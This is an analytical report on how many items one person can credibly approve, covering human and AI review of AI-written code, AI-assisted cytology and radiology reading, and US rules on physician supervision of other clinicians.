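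Survey respondents also reported some improvements. Asked about pull-request descriptions, 47% said that they lack needed context less often than before, and 20% said more often. Respondents were evenly split on whether changes arrive with worse evidence of testing. They also said that authors ignore review comments less often, although the interviewees had complained of the opposite. Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees, whom they had picked for their heavy loads, see more of the problems.

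Among respondents, 71% also agreed that they now concentrate more on higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some welcomed this change because automated tools deal with small faults first, while others described it as the only way to cope with the volume of code. If a reviewer judges the design and leaves the individual lines to software, their approval covers less than it appears to, unless the team makes that division of work explicit.

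### Open-source projects

Human review declined at He and colleagues' company, but not everywhere. Findings from public projects are mixed, partly because researchers disagree about who counts as a reviewer.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in general use, with the nine months to June 2026. In the later period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the merged pull requests in which they found no trace of AI, the same as in 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but that gap disappeared when they weighted the figures by contributor.

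Human review fell most sharply for accounts that submit changes in bulk. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts with at least 300 merged pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and under 30% at the low point in the later period. Among repositories that were active throughout, the later figure was about 40%, so some of the decline comes from a change in which projects were active.

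Human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate on pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% on the others. Over the same period, the code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%, to about 2.8 times the earlier amount. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that much more code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. This comparison is rough because the growth figure covers 337 regular contributors, while the comment rates cover a much wider group. But it fits the pattern at He and colleagues' company, where each reviewer wrote about as many comments as before while the amount of code grew.

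Fewer comments per line may not mean that reviewers are paying less attention, because AI tends to write wordier code and long stretches of routine lines may need no comment. AI use was detected in about 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period, but that is a minimum, so the "no trace" group surely contains AI-written code too. Bodkin and colleagues treat the figures as a warning sign rather than a measurement of understanding, and propose testing understanding directly through "comprehension audits".

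Two other studies of open-source projects reach different conclusions about AI-written pull requests. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) used data from 2025 and separated changes that people submitted with an AI's help from changes that AI accounts submitted by themselves. In the first group, 79% of merged changes had no comment or review from any person other than the submitter, compared with 19.8% for changes by people alone. For the AI accounts' changes, merged or not, the figure was only 1.3%.

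Maintainers nearly always reviewed changes submitted by a bot, but they accepted most changes that a person submitted with a bot's help after little or no review. The human name may have reassured them, and people may also have used AI for easy jobs, as Gao and colleagues suspect. The researchers did not link usernames belonging to the same person, so some apparent newcomers whose changes were merged within hours may have been regular members approving their own work.

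Agarwal and colleagues examined full project histories and found that the share of merged pull requests written by AI agents that had no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual level for human-written ones. But in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, against 21.5% of the human ones, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer is really the author.

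The second reading is closer to the purpose of a sign-off. Whoever directs an agent has already decided what it should build and, like any author, wants it to work. They can sign off on the result and be accountable for it, but they are not an independent reviewer.

### AI reviewing code that AI wrote

The largest change at He and colleagues' company was that software took over much of the first reading of code. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many faults automated review catches, and there is little independent evidence on that.

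Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a version of Claude now checks every proposed change to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company estimated that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That helps explain how engineers there can merge so much code without spending the whole day on review.

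Catching a third of the bugs is impressive, since they had already got past whatever checks the company used at the time. But Anthropic calculated the figure for its own product, with no count of false alarms. The figure also measures Claude as an addition to the older checks, when the more pressing question is how it does as a replacement. Suppose 100 faults arrive, human reviewers catch 60, and Claude catches a third of the 40 they miss. Then about 27 get through. If the humans stop reading, the number that get through depends on how many of those 60 Claude would catch, which the retrospective analysis didn't measure.

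The amount of code matters too. A reviewer that catches a third of the bugs offsets a 50% increase in their number (1 ÷ ⅔ = 1.5). Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the productivity gain, and many of its staff think Claude's code is now about as good as a person's. But if bugs increase even roughly in proportion to lines of code, this reviewer can't offset the extra bugs on its own.

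The older bugs also came from code that Anthropic credits to its engineers, so the analysis mostly tested an AI on human mistakes. An AI reviewing code written by the same model may miss the same problems the model missed when writing it. Developers in Newman and colleagues' study often ran several AI reviewers, or several passes, over one pull request and rated this among the most useful ways to make automated review more accurate. Some interviewees said, though, that the extra agents sometimes caught the same issues.

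In the survey, 82% of those developers had used AI to review code. Among those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviewing, 4% said it had made it worse, and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet developers who used AI review were slightly more likely to struggle with the volume of review work, a small but statistically significant difference.

Newman and colleagues think that heavy loads push people towards AI review, and their interviews support that. The comparison could also easily miss a benefit, because so few respondents had never tried the tools. It is still evidence against the idea that an AI assistant solves the volume problem by itself. A reviewer who saves ten minutes on each pull request may save no time overall if twice as many arrive. Somebody also has to read what the assistant wrote, and 53% said that AI comments were too long or complex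 at least half the time.

Accuracy is the bigger worry. Of those asked, 54% said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. One interviewee described commission errors, in which code authors introduce new faults by following AI comments that look sensible but are wrong. Developers suggested remedies for most of their difficulties with automated review, but none for relying on it too much.

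### Who has to approve

Organisations dealing with large amounts of AI-written code have adopted opposite rules on human review. StrongDM, a software company that builds some of its products with AI agents, instructs those agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", as Newman and colleagues quote it. According to the same researchers, Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, and OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security advice, require human review of every pull request, citing security and the need for a person to take responsibility.

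StrongDM's ban on human code review is coherent if a company believes that reviewers will mostly skim this much code. The ban stops the company from collecting meaningless approvals and shifts the effort to tests and tools. In effect, the company certifies its process instead of approving each change. But no reviewer will then catch a fault that nobody thought to test for. Engineers also lose what they would learn from review, so the company may have nobody who can fix what the agents cannot.

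Anthropic's engineers still review Claude's work. But according to Bodkin and colleagues, Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool Claude Code, has placed Anthropic at the third step of a scale of AI adoption, where software does the reviewing and people step in only for exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic warns that if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will become the bottleneck to AI development.

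According to press reports in March 2026, Amazon began requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Such a rule puts someone with the right experience behind each change, but it also reduces the number of people who can sign. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 71 of the 386 developers with known job levels were staff or principal engineers, the two most senior engineering grades. If only they could sign, then at 44 pull requests per developer per month, 90% of them AI-authored, each would have to approve more than 200 a month, or about ten every working day. If the next grade down could also sign, each person would have to approve about 85 a month. The effect of such a rule therefore depends heavily on who counts as senior and on whether the company takes other work off those people.

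Open-source maintainers cannot assign anyone more hours, so their rules tend to place demands on contributors. Gao and colleagues found projects that ask people to disclose any use of AI, one that tells them an AI-written summary alone is not enough, and one that asks for certain files to be written by a person with little AI help. Such rules were still rare in 2025. Of 145 projects whose documents contained terms such as "agent" or the name of an AI coding tool, only 19 addressed how contributors should use such tools.

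The developers Newman and colleagues surveyed also most often favored changes that shift work back to the author. Asked to pick the two most helpful changes from a list that left out AI tools, 27% chose an expectation that authors review their own change before submitting it, and 26% chose giving reviewers more of the author's reasons. Only 11% chose assigning more people or hours to review. The survey collected opinions, and the researchers did not test whether any of these changes leads to better code.

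Having developers review their own changes first takes little effort and addresses the problem of people submitting code they cannot explain, but it does not add a second reader. Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners expect a blanket review rule to slow everything, and a rule that reserves human approval for risky changes to let routine ones through quickly. Sorting changes this way means judging which code nobody needs to read. At He and colleagues' company, about a third of pull requests were already going without human review, and the researchers advise companies to decide in advance which ones may.

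## How many scans or slides can one reader sign for?

Software companies decide for themselves how fast people review code, but US law bars anyone from screening more than 100 cervical smear slides for signs of cancer in 24 hours. Federal law sets no such limit for radiologists, so research on speed and error is the main guide to how many scans one radiologist can credibly sign.

### The 100-slide cap

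In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal published an exposé of "Pap mills", laboratories that gave their smear screeners an incentive to rush. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, credits the exposé with opening the way to federal regulation. Some screeners at the time had quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Witnesses told a Senate hearing in January 1988 that 20% to 40% of smear results were inaccurate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Backs Stricter Medical Lab Rules* (1988). Congress responded with a law, now in the U.S. Code (2011), requiring the health department to set a maximum number of slides per person per day. The department set it at 100 in a 1992 rule, whose history appears in CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009).

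Screeners, known as cytotechnologists, must spend at least eight hours on 100 slides. Anyone who screens for less of the day has a proportionally lower limit:

maximum slides = hours spent screening × 100 / 8

Four hours of screening therefore allows 50 slides, and the fastest legal pace is 12.5 slides an hour, or 4.8 minutes a slide. The regulation, as published in the eCFR, also requires laboratories to record how many slides each person examined and how many hours they took. Most sign-offs leave no record of how long the signer spent.

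Laboratories may not treat the legal limit of 100 as a target. The pathologist in charge must set a personal limit for each screener based on past accuracy, and review it every six months. But Robert Bredt, who oversaw laboratory accreditation in part of the United States, estimated to Paxton that 95% to 99% of screeners had a personal limit equal to the legal maximum. He said he had never known a laboratory to catch someone going over the limit. He found the breaches himself, with a calculator, and the laboratory then had to rescreen everything that person had read that day.

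### Which smears a pathologist signs

A pathologist must confirm and sign every smear that the screener considers abnormal. If the screener considers a smear normal, the laboratory can report it without a pathologist seeing it, but a pathologist, a supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist must re-read at least 10% of these cases before the results go out. The re-read cases must include a random selection and some from women at higher risk of cervical cancer.

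Suppose a screener reads 100 slides and finds 10 abnormal. A pathologist looks at those 10, a second reader looks at 9 of the other 90, and the remaining 81 are reported on the screener's reading alone. The second reading catches few mistakes. If the screener wrongly passes two abnormal smears a day, a 10% sample will include one of them about every five days, and the second reader might miss it too. The second reading is more useful for identifying screeners who miss too much, because the pathologist has to use the results when setting each screener's limit.

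Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that officials had decided on the numbers, including the limit of 100, "without any scientific backing". The reference site PathologyOutlines lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the UK. Moriarty suggested deciding what share of abnormal smears the test must catch, then setting the limit at the pace that achieves it. If catching 95% meant reading 40 slides a day, the limit would be 40.

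States can set stricter limits than the federal government. New York has long allowed a screener to read 80 cervical slides a day, or up to 96 with special approval. In August 2026 it proposed raising its limit to the federal 100 slides, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026).

### Counting a computer-assisted slide as half

Regulators had to decide how to count slides once computers began to help read them. In 2003 the FDA, which regulates medical devices, approved an imaging system that picks out 22 small areas of each slide. The screener looks at those areas and can pass the slide if they are clean, but must otherwise examine all of it. The FDA first allowed 200 slides a day with this system, and 170 with a rival system it approved in 2008. Government inspectors later found that both devices had trouble with certain abnormal cells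 and that laboratories were miscounting their workloads, according to Gagnon (2012), in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*. In 2010 the agencies settled on a single count:

0.5 × (slides with selected areas only) + 1 × (slides read in full without the device) + 1.5 × (slides with selected areas, then read in full) ≤ 100

If a screener uses the device on every slide and then reads a share f of them in full, the daily limit is 100 / (0.5 + f) slides. That is 133 slides if the screener reads a quarter of them in full, and 200 if none. Counting slides this way sensibly reflects effort, but it sets the highest limit for screeners who find the fewest reasons to look further.

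Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, tested what happens when screeners speed up with the 2003 device. Three cytotechnologists worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then for three weeks as fast as they felt was safe, then for two weeks towards a target about 15% higher again. Other staff re-read every slide. Between the opening and closing phases:

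- output rose from 88 slides a day to 118, and time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7;
- the share of slides that the screeners read in full fell from 25% to 20%;
- the share they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%;
- the abnormal smears they missed rose from 11 to 21, or from 3.8% to 7.0% of abnormal smears.

The increase in misses was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the fall in abnormal findings was. The paper's counts for each screener give a final rate of 8.6% rather than 8.3%, which makes little difference. With only three screeners at one laboratory, the study can't identify a safe maximum. The screeners said afterwards that they had started treating subtle warning signs as normal. Two had used a timer to keep pace, and all agreed they could not work like that routinely.

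The screeners would also have been within the limit that regulators adopted later that year. In the fastest phase, they screened 118 slides a day and read 20% of them in full, which counts as 83 slides against a limit of 84 for the 6.7 hours they spent screening. According to CAP Today, the American Society of Cytopathology called the federal limit extremely high and recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day, counted the same way.

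Newer AI systems make this weighting more important. On its product page for the Genius® Digital Diagnostics System, Hologic advertises that slides read with its AI count as half a slide each, and that studies show about 50% less review time per case. A modelling study for the UK's National Health Service estimated that the same system would cut reading and reporting time from 12.9 to 4.0 minutes a slide, according to IBMS, the professional body for biomedical scientists. At that rate, a reader could get through 120 slides in eight hours instead of 37. The study modelled staff time, so it cannot show how many abnormal smears that reader would miss.

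### How fast radiologists read, and how often they err

Radiology has no natural unit like the slide. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of reports with and without errors, in which the radiologists took about 25 minutes for a CT scan and one minute for an X-ray. At those speeds, six hours of reading covers about 14 CT scans or 360 X-rays. A cap on scans would therefore mean little unless it weighted each type.

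The best-known experiment on speed is a pilot by Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015), *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies*. Five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at a faster one, producing 60 reports at each speed. They made 6 major misses at normal speed (10%) and 16 at the faster speed (about 27%). Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

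The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but a rough 95% confidence interval for the increase is 3 to 30 percentage points. That interval is too narrow, because it treats the 60 reports as independent when they came from only five people. Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several centres, with a case mix closer to a normal workload.

The comparison that AuntMinnieEurope reported found no such effect. Its researchers looked back at ordinary clinical work and found that CT reports with errors had taken 25.8 minutes on average, compared with 25.0 for the others. They had only 27 CT scans with errors, and reading times varied so much that they could not rule out a difference of eight minutes in either direction. Studying past work also hides some of the effect of speed, because difficult scans take longer and produce more errors. An experiment that makes the same people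 hurry avoids that problem, although it may make them hurry more than they would at work.

Other studies are consistent with the pilot but do not establish the size of the effect. Yee (2022), in *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors*, reported that neuroradiologists made more errors on shifts with more scans. *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* compared perception errors, where the radiologist fails to see an abnormality, with errors of interpretation. Perception errors occurred at a faster reading pace (6.0 cases an hour against 5.0) and later in the shift (around the 24th case rather than the 18th). The study included only cases with errors, so it does not give the risk of an error at either pace, but it suggests that hurried readers' errors are mostly failures to notice something. Software that marks suspicious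 areas might catch these errors.

Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that the radiologists Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin have warned against generalising from small pilots to all radiologists. A radiologist who is always fast may simply be good at the job, which is different from a careful reader being made to speed up. The evidence better supports limiting how far an employer may push each reader beyond their usual pace than setting the same limit for everybody.

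So far, much of the extra work has had to wait. Turnaround times for reading outpatient scans in the United States more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, according to a Neiman Health Policy Institute study cited by Aidoc (2026), which sells AI for radiology.

### AI in place of a second reader

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every screening mammogram, so AI can save time there without leaving any image unread. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this by randomly assigning 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial system highlighted suspicious areas and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

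| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading workload | 44% lower | baseline |
| Cancers detected at screening | 29% more | baseline |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The workload and detection figures come from earlier analyses, summarised in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. The sensitivity and specificity figures come from the final results, reported in epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*.

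Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Finding more harmless cancers would not reduce the number of interval cancers.

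The rates in the table amount to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group. Because these numbers are small, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about a third fewer with AI to nearly a fifth more. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse than double reading, and HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes the result in those terms. AusDoc's claim of a 12% cut is stronger than the evidence supports. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports fewer advanced and aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging but rests on even smaller numbers.

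Ordinary double reading takes two readings per woman. Replacing the second reader cuts that by 44%, to about 1.1, so the same radiologists could screen nearly 1.8 times as many women. Better AI can't more than double the number screened as long as one radiologist still reads every mammogram. Gommers suggested that the reduced workload could free radiologists for other clinical work and shorten waiting times, according to AJMC. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to replace.

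### Why removing the signer is a bigger step

In MASAI, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, and the trial measured how well radiologists did with AI support. It did not show how many cancers the AI would have missed on its own.

Suppose that a radiologist and an AI system each catch 70% of cancers, and the clinic follows up whatever either of them finds. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of cancers get past both (30% of 30%), so together they catch 91%. Without the radiologist, the clinic catches only 70%. The radiologist adds less if the two tend to miss the same cancers. Removing the last human reader also means that no clinician has judged the image, so the hospital has to decide who answers for a missed cancer.

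The benefit of keeping a radiologist depends on whether they will disagree with the software when it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones about 25%, and very experienced ones about 45%.

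Those results are compatible with MASAI's because a system that is usually right does more good than harm, even if radiologists follow its errors. But the results undermine the idea that a radiologist's signature is an independent check on the software.

### Drafted reports and the radiologist's liability

AI can also draft the radiologist's report. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang et al., 2025) followed nearly 24,000 X-ray reports at a US hospital system, half of them written with AI drafts. The drafts cut the average time per report from 189 seconds to 160, about 15%, and reviewers found no loss of quality in a sample. In a six-hour day, that would allow about 135 reports instead of 114. The gain is modest because the radiologist still has to read the image.

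Vendors report larger savings. DeepHealth (2026) announced in July that the FDA had cleared its breast ultrasound software, which it said reduced interpretation time by 37% in a study with 16 radiologists. The software drafts a report, but the radiologist makes the final assessment. In June, Aidoc received an FDA "breakthrough" designation for software that drafts chest X-ray reports. The designation speeds up development and review but does not authorise sales. Aidoc lists automation bias among the known risks and says that a clinician will keep final approval.

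Radiologists who give final approval remain liable, and AI may increase that liability. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed version, 56% found against the radiologist when no AI was involved, and 73% did when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% found against the radiologist, which was not significantly different from the case without AI. The lung-cancer version showed the same pattern, with corresponding figures of 65%, 79% and 64%.

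The participants read short descriptions online, without lawyers, expert witnesses or deliberation. But a radiologist who expects real juries to judge the same way has a reason to follow up every AI flag, even one that looks false, because jurors never see the cases where ignoring a flag was correct. That might catch some real disease, but it would also send healthy patients for more tests. Agreeing with an AI that finds nothing gives radiologists little legal protection, so the threat of a lawsuit still gives them a reason to read those scans carefully.

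### Images that no specialist reads

Authorising an AI device does not usually allow it to replace the reader. By the end of 2025, the FDA's list had 1,430 authorisations for AI devices, 76.5% of them through its radiology panel, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026). GigHz, a software company whose founder led the analysis, cautions that the figures do not measure clinical use or whether the devices replace doctors.

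Diabetic eye screening is the clearest exception. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to check retinal photographs for diabetic damage without a clinician interpreting them. In the trial behind that decision, run in primary care clinics, the software detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. If 200 of 1,000 patients had such disease, it would miss about 26 and refer about 74 others unnecessarily.

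Regulators could accept those errors because the task is narrow. The software answers one question about one disease, an eye specialist examines the patients it refers, and the others return for another test in a year. In effect, the developer certifies the process. Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company, has argued that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' mistakes.

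In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist if it classifies them as normal and passes the rest on to one. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It passed on 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1%, while the radiologists' original reports had identified only 72%. To miss so few, it had to pass on most of the normal X-rays too, and it cleared only 120 of 429.

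ChestLink would therefore have reported 130 X-rays by itself, including 10 abnormal ones, and left more than 90% of the reading to radiologists. Chest X-rays take only about a minute each, so removing 8.5% of them from a daily list of 360 saves a radiologist about half an hour. The saving would be larger in a clinic where most X-rays are normal.

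## How many clinicians may one physician supervise?

The cap on smear slides is unusual because it limits the number of items. In most of medicine, US law instead regulates how a physician oversees other clinicians, sometimes by limiting how many one physician may supervise and sometimes through rules on meetings or charts. These clinicians are mainly physician assistants (PAs) and nurse practitioners (NPs), who examine patients, diagnose illness and prescribe drugs without having gone to medical school. According to *Legal requirements for supervising non-physician clinicians*, a guide from the American Academy of Family Physicians, nearly all states require PAs to have some physician supervision or collaboration, while some let NPs practise independently.

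### State limits

California used to let a physician supervise no more than four physician assistants (PAs). A 2023 law allowed eight if the PAs were doing home health evaluations or annual wellness visits, according to the state's Physician Assistant Board. A second law extended the limit of eight to every setting from January 2026. The law firm summary Hanson Bridgett's *New California Law Will Allow Physicians to Supervise More Physician Assistants* presents the change as a help to facilities that are short of physicians. A shortage is a reason to want a higher limit, but it is not evidence that a physician can oversee eight PAs as well as four. The second law also directs the board to study how other states organise PA practice, according to National Law Review's *AB 1501 Becomes Law* (2025), but legislators doubled the limit without waiting for the results.

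Other states regulate different things:

| State and profession | Maximum per physician | Contact or review the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| California, PAs | 8 at any one time | Terms set in a written practice agreement |
| Missouri, NPs (as of 2024) | 6 full-time equivalents, counting PAs too | Physician reviews 10% of charts every 14 days, and 20% of those with controlled drugs |
| North Carolina, NPs | No limit | Monthly meetings for six months, then one every six months |
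| Arizona, NPs | No physician needed | None |

California limits how many PAs a physician may supervise at one time, so its wording arguably lets a physician oversee one group in the morning and another in the afternoon. Missouri's limit is based on working hours, so two half-time NPs count as one. Missouri also requires the physician to review some of the NPs' work, which North Carolina's meeting schedule does not.

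### Physicians who supervise for a monthly fee

A nurse practitioner (NP) in North Carolina who wants to open a clinic must first find a physician willing to supervise. The country has plenty of physicians for this on average. The American Medical Association, the main doctors' lobby, reported one NP for every 2.75 physicians in 2023 in *Series details problems with lax nurse-practitioner training standards*. But many large health systems forbid their physicians to supervise anyone outside the system, as Vitaglione (2025) reported for North Carolina Health News. Companies now match NPs with physicians for a fee, and advertise the work to physicians as a "side hustle".

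NPs told Vitaglione that they paid between $250 and $1,150 a month for physician supervision. *NP Collaborative Practice Agreements* (2026), a guide from the staffing firm DirectShifts, gives a similar range of $500 to $1,200 a month for most arrangements. One nurse paid $6,000 a year for supervision that, judging by the messages she supplied, consisted of check-in texts from the physician and her replies that all was well. Another said that her monthly review was a 15-minute conversation about one patient. A clinic owner's supervisor sent one group text a month to around ten NPs.

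If ten NPs each see ten patients a day for 20 working days a month, they handle 2,000 visits. A physician who discusses one patient a month with each NP for 15 minutes spends two and a half hours on 0.5% of those visits. The physician might still be useful if the NPs called about difficult cases, but one NP told Vitaglione that she had never needed her supervisor's help and could take questions to other colleagues. A manager at one matching company said that the company gives NPs a backup if a physician withdraws, and that many NPs could not open a practice without such services. Both of the manager's claims may be true, but they concern access to a supervisor rather than the quality of the supervision.

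Vitaglione relied on a few NPs who want the requirement abolished, some of whom used only an initial or a pseudonym. A California case gives firmer evidence that a supervisor can know almost nothing about the work. In January 2024, the physician Anika Moore agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $25,000 in penalties over her supervision of the NP Sarah Erny. *District Attorney Dan Dow Announces Settlement* (2024), from the San Luis Obispo County District Attorney's Office, reports that Erny opened her own medical office and prescribed hundreds of controlled medications over two years without Moore's knowledge. Moore lived in Massachusetts and believed that Erny worked in a clinic with other physicians, the radio station KPRL reported. According to *The Dr. Sarah Case*, by the matching company Zivian Health, court documents record that Moore had only skimmed the collaboration agreement.

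Moore's case concerned a single NP, so Moore was within any limit on numbers. The penalty came only after the prescribing and roughly equaled two and a half years of fees at $800 a month.

Billing rules give practices another reason to put a physician's name on an NP's work. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays 85% of the physician's rate when an NP or PA bills directly. *Frequency Of Indirect Billing To Medicare*, by Patel, Huskamp and colleagues, describes how practices can instead bill these visits through a supervising physician, in which case the claims data do not show who saw the patient.

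### Four anaesthetics at once

Medicare's rule on anaesthesia says much more about what the supervisor must do. An anaesthesiologist, a physician who specialises in anaesthesia, can direct up to four operations at once while nurse anaesthetists or other qualified staff stay with the patients. The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Conditions for payment*, requires the anaesthesiologist to do seven things for each patient:

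- examine the patient beforehand;
- prescribe the anaesthesia plan;
- take part personally in its most demanding stages, including putting the patient under and waking them where those apply;
- make sure that qualified people do the rest;
- check on the patient frequently during the operation;
- stay physically present and available for emergencies;
- provide any care needed afterwards.

The physician must also personally document having met these conditions. Four is a limit on what Medicare pays for as "medical direction", not on how many operations may go ahead. According to *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, from the Medicare claims processor Noridian, an anaesthesiologist who covers more than four cases and does not complete all seven steps is providing "medical supervision", which Medicare pays for differently. For each directed case, the anaesthesiologist and the nurse anaesthetist each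 get half the usual fee. Directing four overlapping cases therefore earns the anaesthesiologist twice as much as personally handling one similar case.

Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts*, tested whether an anaesthesiologist can keep up with such a schedule. They used a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital to count, minute by minute, how many patients were at a critical point, such as going under anaesthesia, being turned face down or waking up. They compared that count with the number of anaesthesiologists available at each supervision ratio. They defined a lapse as at least five minutes with too few anaesthesiologists to attend every critical point.

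Lapses would have occurred on 35% of days with one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms, and on 99% of days with one for every three. The increase is so large because 24 rooms have 12 anaesthesiologists at the first ratio and only 8 at the second, so nine critical points at once, rather than thirteen, are enough to cause a lapse.

Most lapses came in the morning, when the day's first operations started together and each needed the anaesthesiologist for about 22 minutes. Excluding the period up to 8 a.m., a ratio of one to three would have produced lapses on 14% of days, or 62% if the team also had to cover meal and rest breaks. At one to two, the figures were 0% and 2%. Epstein and Dexter did not report results for one to four, but lapses can't be less frequent than at one to three. If four patients supervised by one anaesthesiologist were all ready at the same moment and no colleague could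 help, the fourth would wait 66 minutes.

In a published reply, the anaesthesiologists Abouleish and Stead objected that a real team delays a case until someone is free, and that its members cover for one another. The calculation already allowed for cover, since any anaesthesiologist could go to any room. Their point about delay is stronger, because the lapses were modelled, not observed, and many would have meant a late start rather than an unattended patient. Some colleagues also told Epstein and Dexter that an experienced nurse anaesthetist doesn't need a physician in the room for a straightforward case.

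Hospitals can also complete the paperwork for supervision that did not take place. In 2013 the University of California agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations that anaesthesiologists at its Irvine medical center signed records before the procedures took place. The university denied the claims, according to Insurance Journal (2013). In the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Anesthesia Service Payments*, an auditor describes finding physicians who oversaw procedures on different floors or in different buildings. Federal law did not define "immediately available", so the auditors put on scrubs and walked the operating floor to judge the distances.

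### Whether a higher ratio harms patients

The largest study of the question is Burns and colleagues (2022), *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*. They used records of major surgery, excluding heart surgery, at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They calculated the average number of operations each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering from the times anaesthesiologists signed in and out. They then matched patients on recorded features of the patient, the operation and the hospital, leaving 578,815 people in four groups. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of major complication.

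| Operations covered at once | Patients | Death or major complication |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

The remaining 48,555 patients had an anaesthesiologist to themselves. Compared with the "up to 2" group, the odds of harm were 1.04 times as high in the middle group (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.08) and 1.15 times as high in the top group (1.09 to 1.21). That is about 2 more patients harmed per 1,000 in the middle group and 7 more in the top group. If the number of rooms each anaesthesiologist covered caused the whole difference, about 460 patients in the top group died or had a major complication because of it.

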